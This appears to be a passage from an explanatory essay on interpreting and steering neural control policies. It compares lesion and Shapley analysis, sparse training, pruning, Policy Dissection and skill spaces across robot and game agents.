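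A more direct reply is that disabling one part at a time is the wrong experiment. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) tested this on a 19-cell policy that plays *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary algorithm chose the policy's connections to get a high score. The policy averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

Removing parts one at a time gave seemingly contradictory results. Cutting the connection from cell 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing cell 0 altogether, including that connection, had almost no effect.

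Cell 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input cell −4 excites it, and a loop from cell 0 to itself inhibits it. Without the loop, cell 0 becomes too active and the agent stops responding. Without the input, cell 0 stays quiet whether or not the loop is there.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore disabled parts in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Imagine adding the parts to an empty network one by one, in every possible order. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it joins:

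value of part i = average of [ score(S and i) − score(S) ]

where S is the set of parts already present. With made-up scores, the loop and the input could work like this:

| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Loop and input | 300 |
| Loop only | 300 |
| Input only | 100 |
| Neither | 300 |

The loop doesn't change the score if it joins before the input and raises it by 200 if it joins after, so its value is (0 + 200) / 2 = 100. The input lowers the score by 200 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so its value is −100. Removing only the input from the full network leaves the score at 300, which would suggest that the input has no effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern in the real network, where the loop had a large positive value and the input a large negative one.

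This also limits what we can conclude from the driving network in which Wang and colleagues removed one cell at a time. Three of its eight command cells seemed unnecessary, but the car might crash if all three were removed together.

Shapley values take a lot of computation because n parts have 2ⁿ possible combinations, so researchers have to sample the combinations even in a small network. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that the values measure how much a part contributes, but not what it computes. They used the values to pick out cells, then found the explanation by inspecting those cells' activity. That explanation is incomplete, since cell −4 carries one number from a compressed version of the screen, and they did not work out what on the screen raises that number.

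### Do hypotheses have to come first?

Poeppel and Adolfi argue from the chip and the worm that descriptions of hardware don't reveal its function unless researchers already have some idea of the behaviour they want to explain. For example, a researcher who knows that barn owls can locate a sound in the dark can look for a mechanism that compares the sound's arrival times at the two ears, and will notice that nerve fibres vary systematically in length. Without knowing about the behaviour, the researcher would have little reason to measure the fibres.

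Jonas and Kording are more optimistic about methods. They suggest that better analysis could search for hierarchical structure directly or compare several processors. But they also say that anyone who knew the chip contained adders could have looked for them, which supports Poeppel and Adolfi's point.

Engineers designed the chip in modules, so a short description of it exists, but training doesn't guarantee that a policy has one. The best hope may be to make such a description more likely during training.

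### Training language models with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried this with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each cell then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many cells.

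They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it well with every other part fixed at its average activation. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuits were sufficient by design, and they were also necessary, because removing them from the full network severely damaged performance.

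The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One cell detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is above a threshold, say 0.15.

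| Text so far | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one bracket |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two brackets |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one bracket (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two brackets (wrong) |

The numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them in the model. Lengthening the list even caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. These results support the explanation much more strongly than a plot of cell activity would, because it predicted failures nobody had looked for. The useful part of the explanation is also short: the model averages brackets and compares the result with a threshold.

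The results come from favourable cases. For detailed study, Gao and colleagues chose three tasks that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. On harder tasks, many cells still had several roles. The method also requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training for the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to scale it beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

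### What carries over to policies

The training method doesn't depend on language, so a designer could also keep only the largest weights of a policy network after each training step. Many control networks are small enough that the size limit doesn't matter. The maze network that tracks cheese is well below the limit, but robot policies built from language models are far above it.

The tests are harder to transfer to reinforcement learning policies. A Python task has one correct answer at one point in the text, and a circuit for "turn left here" would likewise explain only one decision. To explain a whole manoeuvre, researchers would also have to trace how each action changes the next observation.

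Learning from reward might also require more connections than learning from fixed examples, because a weight that seems useless at the end of training may have been needed for exploration earlier. Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021), in *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by comparing agents that learned from reward with agents that imitated an expert. In each round, they trained the network, removed the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero and reset the others to their starting values. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain (0.8¹⁰). Both kinds of agent could lose a similar share of their weights before their performance dropped.

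### Which inputs the pruned agents kept

The pruning often removed every connection from an input, so the agent could no longer observe it. On cart-pole, the agents kept the pole's angle and angular velocity but lost the cart's position and velocity. The remaining inputs also made sense in small versions of Atari games. The *Space Invaders* agent could observe enemy bullets only when they were one step away, which is just soon enough to dodge.

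Vischer and colleagues checked the result by training new networks on only the remaining inputs, and the networks learned the tasks. This is more convincing evidence of which inputs matter than a saliency map, because the agent manages without the others. But which inputs matter depends on how the simulator defines the task. The first worm circuit, which used the same two inputs, let its cart drift, so a longer run or a shorter track could make the cart's position necessary.

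The result also depends on the network's starting weights. A common method gives smaller starting weights to layers with more inputs. Cart-pole has only four inputs, so the first layer starts with larger weights than the later ones, and pruning tends to leave them in place. Vischer and colleagues had to make the first layer's starting weights ten times smaller to find the unnecessary inputs reliably. An input may therefore survive pruning because of the starting weights rather than the task.

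Pruning shortened the list of parts and identified the inputs the agent needs, but it did not explain what the agent does with those inputs or what the remaining connections in deeper layers mean.

### What full access contributes

Full access is most useful once someone has an idea to test. Suppose an engineer suspects that a group of transistors adds two one-bit numbers. There are only four cases: 0 + 0 gives 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 give 1, and 1 + 1 gives 0 with 1 to carry. The engineer can run all four in the simulator and, if the results match, call the whole group an "adder" in any explanation of the chip. But the idea of looking for an adder comes from knowing what computers do.

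The Sokoban researchers likewise started from a definition of planning and used their access to the network to test it.

A policy's behaviour also depends on things outside the network. The explanation "the car is backing up to get a run at the hill" relies on the slope, the weak engine and the flag. None of these is a cell or a connection, so a complete list of the network's parts leaves them out. Someone who adds the equations of the mountain car can calculate every step of the run, but still has to notice that the car moves left to gain speed for the climb to the right.

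The argument for cell-level transparency is therefore right that someone who checks a small controller can find any cause of its behavior, but wrong to equate the list of causes with the explanation. A person also needs a description in terms of larger units, such as an adder, a route or a run-up, and has to find that description before testing it against the cells.

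## Can readable cells do the work of a skill space?

A skill such as "turn right" is one of these larger units. With a good skill space, people can name what an agent is doing, request a behaviour, reuse it on a new task and plan with it. Readable cells can replace the skill space only if they support the same uses:

- Naming: someone who sees the activations can say which behaviour is under way.
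- Requesting: setting a cell produces the behaviour without breaking everything else.
- Reuse: the cell has the same effect on a new task.
- Planning: someone can predict where the agent will be when the behaviour ends, and so what it can do next.

*MIMIC-MJX* (2025) illustrates what reuse requires. A policy first learns to imitate recorded animal movement, which produces a decoder that turns a latent "motor intention" into muscle or joint commands. A new upper level then learns a different task by sending intentions to this decoder, so the new policy can only do what the decoder can express. The simulated rodent's footfalls closely resembled those of real rodents, while a policy trained from scratch moved in an unnatural, jittery way.

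Readable cells have advantages of their own. They offer a trace from sensor to action, and a place to look when something goes wrong.

### Two accounts of a parking rover

In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) trained the worm circuit to drive a rover forward, left, forward, right, forward and then stop. Suppose, as an illustration, that a second rover has four named skills and an upper level that runs them in this order, switching at each checkpoint. Both rovers are in the middle of the right turn.

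| Question | Skill label: "turn right" | Command cell: AVA is highly active |
|---|---|---|
| What happens next? | It drives forward, then stops | The turn continues while AVA stays high, and fades soon after AVA drops |
| Why now? | It reached the checkpoint for the turn | Signals from the position and orientation cells raised AVA |
| What if a sensor fails? | The current stage may end too early or too late | One sensory cell gives a wrong voltage, and a reader can trace where it leads |

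The skill label predicts behavior further ahead, but only because the upper level stores the sequence of skills. "Drive forward" occurs three times in that sequence, followed once by a left turn, once by a right turn and once by a stop, so the label alone doesn't determine what comes next. AVA's activity gives a more exact prediction over a shorter time. The right-turn motor cell has a time constant of about 0.65 seconds, so it gets roughly four fifths of the way to a new steady value within a second. To find out what comes after the turn, a reader would have to simulate the circuit and the rover together.

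"Why now?" is easier to answer with the cells. A reader can calculate the current that each connection sends into AVA, find the one that changed, and follow it back to a sensor. This gives the cause, such as a change in the position reading, but not the purpose, which is to line the rover up with the parking space. The skill-based rover has a readable answer only if its upper level follows a written rule. If a neural network picks the skills, a skill's label doesn't show why the network picked it at that moment.

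Suppose one of the position readings freezes while the rover drives forward. The skill log would show "drive forward" for too long, so a reader could tell that something was wrong but not what. In the circuit, one sensory cell's voltage would stay flat while the forward motor cell was active. That would narrow down the possible causes, though a flat voltage can also be normal, for instance when the rover drives parallel to one axis. The reader could then hold that cell constant in the simulator and predict the path the rover would take with that fault. The rover paper did not test a sensor failure, so this advantage is unproven.

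### Matching cells to movements by frequency

The strongest evidence that cells could take over from skills comes from a method called Policy Dissection. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, borrowed the idea from experiments in which neuroscientists stimulate a monkey's motor cortex and watch which movement follows. The method needs no retraining:

1. Run the trained policy for five episodes. Record the activation of every cell and every movement attribute of interest, such as speed, height or turning rate.
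2. Cut each recording into overlapping windows of 64 time steps and calculate how much power it has at each frequency. The result is a spectrogram, SG.
3. For each attribute, choose the cell whose spectrogram is closest to that of the attribute:

 discrepancy = ‖SG(cell) − SG(attribute)‖

4. To evoke a behaviour, replace the chosen cell's output with a constant v.

Suppose the turning rate has a power of 9 at low frequencies and 1 at high ones. A cell with powers of 8 and 1 has a discrepancy of 1, while a cell with powers of 2 and 7 has a discrepancy of about 9.2, so the method picks the first cell.

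The spectrogram leaves out timing, so two legs that swing half a cycle apart have the same spectrogram. In a walking robot, many joints and cells also share the rhythm of the stride. Matching spectrograms is therefore a way to find candidate cells, and the evidence comes from activating them.

Timing comes back in when the method sets v:

v = c × ρ, with ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π

Here p is the average phase difference between the cell and the attribute at the attribute's main frequency, and c sets the strength. If the two rise and fall together, p is 0 and ρ is 1. If one rises as the other falls, p is π and ρ is −1, so a negative v should increase the attribute.

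This formula fits poorly with Li and colleagues' description of an activated cell as setting the rate at which the attribute changes. When an attribute oscillates, its rate of change runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of it. A cell that fitted the description perfectly would therefore have p = π/2 and ρ = 0, and the formula would leave it at zero. Real phases will seldom be so exact, and the researchers usually chose c by trying values and watching the robot, which probably mattered more than the formula.

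### Backflips from a policy trained to walk

Li and colleagues evoked a wide range of behaviours, all in simulation.

| Agent | Behaviours evoked |
|---|---|
| Ant | stopping, spinning, moving sideways |
| Walker (two legs) | slowing down, hopping on one leg |
| BipedalWalker | jumping, flipping forwards, standing up from a split |
| A1 (four legs) | turning, stopping |
| Cassie (two legs) | crouching, walking on tiptoe, jumping, flipping backwards |
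| Car | braking, changing lanes |

Cassie's training had rewarded it only for moving forward. For the backflip, the researchers simultaneously activated the cells matched to height, pitch and knee force. If the two knees push unequally, the robot also starts to roll, and another cell can correct this.

The driving experiment tested whether such requests are useful. The policy learned on 50 roads with about two other cars each, then drove on 20 new roads with about six cars each, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five licensed drivers watched and could step in. The table gives the results for a policy trained with PPO. Each collision adds at least 1 to the cost.

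| Who drives | Steps with human input | Cost | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0 | 3.37 | 75% |
| Human alone | 406 | 0.47 | 95% |
| Policy, with the human steering during takeovers | 31 | 0.32 | 92% |
| Policy, with the human activating cells | 2.6 | 0.05 | 95% |

The success rate of a policy trained by a different algorithm also rose from 75% to 95%. But people reached 95% without the policy, and occasionally taking the wheel worked almost as well as activating cells. So most of the gain in success came from human judgement. The cells saved the person effort, which is what a user wants from a skill, because one key press started a manoeuvre that the policy then carried out.

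The A1 robot shows the same division of labour. It had learned to walk over rough ground without a view of its surroundings. Among obstacles, it covered 6.55 units of distance on its own and 16.94 when a person steered it by activating cells. The steered result was close to the 18.64 of a policy trained on this task with a camera.

Unlike the coloured plots of the worm circuit, these interventions support a causal claim. However, the driving comparison lacks a control in which randomly chosen cells are activated with equally careful tuning, so it doesn't show how much the frequency matching contributed.

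### What the human operator had to supply

Unlike an option in a hierarchical policy, an activated cell has no rule for when to start or stop. Li and colleagues set the duration of Cassie's backflip by hand, because the robot would otherwise keep flipping, and also fixed the length of its jump in advance. Braking hard could tip the A1 robot over, so they added a cell that controls pitch.

The operator also had to choose the right moment to start a behaviour. Some participants found the four-legged robot harder to work with than the car because they didn't consider how the terrain affected its pose. A command to stop while the robot was pitching forward down a slope could make it roll or flip. Planning with a cell would require knowing in advance what its behaviour would do in each situation, and the map from cells to behaviours doesn't include that information. A person did the planning for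 the obstacle course that Cassie completed.

The method also explains little of the network. The driving policy had two layers of 256 cells, and the researchers looked for cells that matched a few attributes. Knowing which cell slows the car doesn't explain why the policy brakes on its own.

### Later attempts to steer through cells

Independent replications of these experiments are hard to find, but later researchers have tried similar interventions on much larger models. Häon and colleagues fixed the activations of cells associated with words such as "slow" and had mixed results on a real robot arm. The "low" and "slow" cells clearly changed the policy's behaviour, while "high" and "fast" gave about the same results as no steering. For speed, they calculated what each steered version of the policy would do but let the arm carry out only the unsteered actions, so the cells never slowed the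 arm itself. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies the same kind of override to models that navigate by following instructions.

In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tested how such steering affects the task itself. They activated ten motion-related cells in OpenVLA on four sets of simulated tasks, either at a fixed strength or with a controller that adjusted the strength based on the gripper's measured speed. The figures below are averages over the four sets. "Excess speed" measures how far the gripper exceeds 20 cm/s when it moves fast.

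| Steering for higher speed | Excess speed (cm/s) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.01 | 71.4% |
| Fixed at 5 | 3.03 | 71.6% |
| Fixed at 10 | 3.00 | 57.9% |
| Fixed at 20 | 4.19 | 1.9% |
| Adjusted by a standard feedback formula | 3.00 | 72.5% |
| Adjusted by a trained controller | 2.95 | 76.1% |

The only setting that made the gripper noticeably faster also made it fail at almost everything. The adjustable versions preserved task success, which Babu and colleagues present as a better trade-off, but by their own measure these versions hardly changed the robot's speed. The trained controller did better on another benchmark, where it raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s while success rose from 40% to 48.9%. However, it needed separate training for each task, so the behaviour was no longer controlled by a cell alone.

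### Spread across cells, time and tasks

Babu and colleagues argue that speed is hard to steer because their policy computes each action from the current observation alone, while speed depends on how the gripper's position changes between observations. No cell can measure speed, then, and a cell whose activation correlates with it may not control it. This slightly overstates the limit on control, because a policy without memory can still move the gripper faster by commanding a larger movement each time. But it is a good argument against naming cells after speed, because one moment's activations can't show whether the robot is speeding up or slowing down unless the observation contains that information.

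Other behaviours exist only in the joint activity of many cells. In *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023) followed the activity of whole layers in a network controlling a simulated walking robot. They treated the activations at each moment as a point, so that a stride traces out a path, and looked for tangling. Tangling occurs when nearby paths run in opposing directions, so it is a property of the joint activity and not of any single cell. Across many gaits, the recurrent layers had less tangled paths than the layers that produce the movements.

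Reuse is the hardest requirement for cells to meet. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a cell's output can shift between models, tasks and moments, so a cell associated with "up" may act differently elsewhere. The worm circuit has the same problem on a small scale, since AVD's role changed with the task.

### Does a small controller avoid these problems?

Defenders of readable cells can reply that much of this evidence comes from large networks. A network of a dozen cells has fewer places where a behaviour could go unnoticed, and recurrent cells can retain information over time. The rover circuit partly supports this reply. Its AVB and forward motor cells have time constants of about 3 and 4 seconds, so their voltages reflect more than the current observation, and the argument about speed doesn't apply to them.

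But the small controllers have passed few of the relevant tests.

| Network | Cells or weights | What researchers did with the cells |
|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit on the rover | 11 cells | Recorded them |
| Worm-inspired driving network | 8 command cells, fed by 20 interneurons and an image network | Recorded them, then removed the command cells one at a time |
| Car in Policy Dissection | 512 cells | Activated a few to request behaviours |
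| OpenVLA | 7 billion weights | Activated small groups to request behaviours |

The studies of small networks interpreted what individual cells do, but only the studies of large networks used cells to request a manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues cite Policy Dissection as related work, but they did not use the driving network's cells in this way. Even the small worm circuit spread some functions across cells. For example, one version of the rover needed both command cells for some right turns.

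One could test the rover directly by holding AVA high at random points on its route. The rover should then turn right, judging by the wiring. It is less clear whether it could return to the parking sequence, because the turn might take it to positions it never reached in training.

### A clear label on an opaque decoder

Skill spaces can fail in the opposite way, when a clearly named skill is carried out by an unreadable network. In *MIMIC-MJX*, the new policy outputs an intention, which the decoder turns into movement. If the simulated animal stumbles, the fault may lie in the decoder even though the intention was sensible, and the skill space doesn't show where to look. The named skills of the game-playing system NEXUS have the same problem.

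A skill label can hide a fault. If a rover's right wheel jams, its log may still show "drive forward" while the rover turns in a circle. To detect the fault, an engineer would have to compare the label with the movement or inspect the signals inside the lower level. Readable cells would make that inspection easier, even if they never replaced the label.

### Named skills with a readable lower level

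Some designs therefore use both. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a simulated fly chooses one of seven named behaviours every 0.1 seconds. One of them plays back a grooming movement. Each of the other six sets two signals, d_L for the three left legs and d_R for the three right ones. A circuit of six oscillators, one per leg, then produces the steps:

rate of change of θ_i = 2πν s(d_i) + Σ r_j w_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i − φ_ij)

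rate of change of r_i = α (|d_i| − r_i)

θ_i is the leg's position in its stepping cycle and r_i is the size of its step. The basic rhythm ν is 12 steps a second, and s(d_i) is −1 for a negative signal, which runs the cycle backwards. The sum keeps the legs coordinated, with strength w_ij. Its offsets φ_ij place the legs in two groups of three that step alternately.

A reader can work out what a command will do. Suppose all the legs have a step size of 1 and the upper level sets d_L = 1 and d_R = 0.5. With α = 20, the right legs' step size falls to 0.5 + 0.5e^(−2), or about 0.57, by the time the upper level chooses again. The left legs keep taking full steps, so the fly should turn right. The skill has a name, and every variable between it and the leg rhythm has a stated role.

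The choice of skill remains opaque because a recurrent network with 256 cells makes it from 310 features, some of which come from an image network. NEXUS reverses this arrangement, with readable rules above and neural networks below. Combining an upper level like NEXUS's with the fly's leg circuit would make both levels readable, at least for tasks where people can write the rules and already know a good rhythm for the legs.

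*Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) keeps more of the learning in the lower level. Its controller follows the known layout of rats' walking circuits. After training without recordings to imitate, a single model moves at several speeds and changes gait naturally. Removing cell types in simulation reproduced gait changes already known to biologists and produced predictions about partial damage that experiments could test. This is a better test of named parts than the worm circuit has had. However, the names refer to cell types, so an explanation at this level covers groups of cells rather than individual ones.

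### How close anyone has come to a direct comparison

None of the papers on Policy Dissection, the worm circuit or the worm-inspired driving network trained a skill space on the same task for comparison. The closest test is by Li and colleagues on ANYmal-C, a simulated four-legged robot whose policy had learned to follow a turning command given as an extra input. To make the robot face a chosen direction, they used the same kind of feedback controller to adjust either the command or, with the command set to zero, the activation of a single cell. Adjusting the cell was about as precise as adjusting the command, but the robot responded slightly more slowly when the target direction changed.

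This shows that a cell can replace a purpose-built input for one attribute. The test is an easy one because the policy had already learned to turn on command, and the chosen cell may lie on the path from the command input to the legs. The test also doesn't involve a learned z, a new task or a sequence of behaviours.

A fuller comparison could use the simulated parking rover. Researchers would train the worm circuit and a policy with a small skill space on the same observations for the same number of runs. They would then show one group of people the command cells and another the active skill, and ask both groups to predict the next stage and to request a right turn from unfamiliar positions. They would also freeze one sensor to see which group finds the fault sooner. To test reuse, they would move the parking space and ask both groups to park the rover there with the cells or skills they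 had already learned to use.
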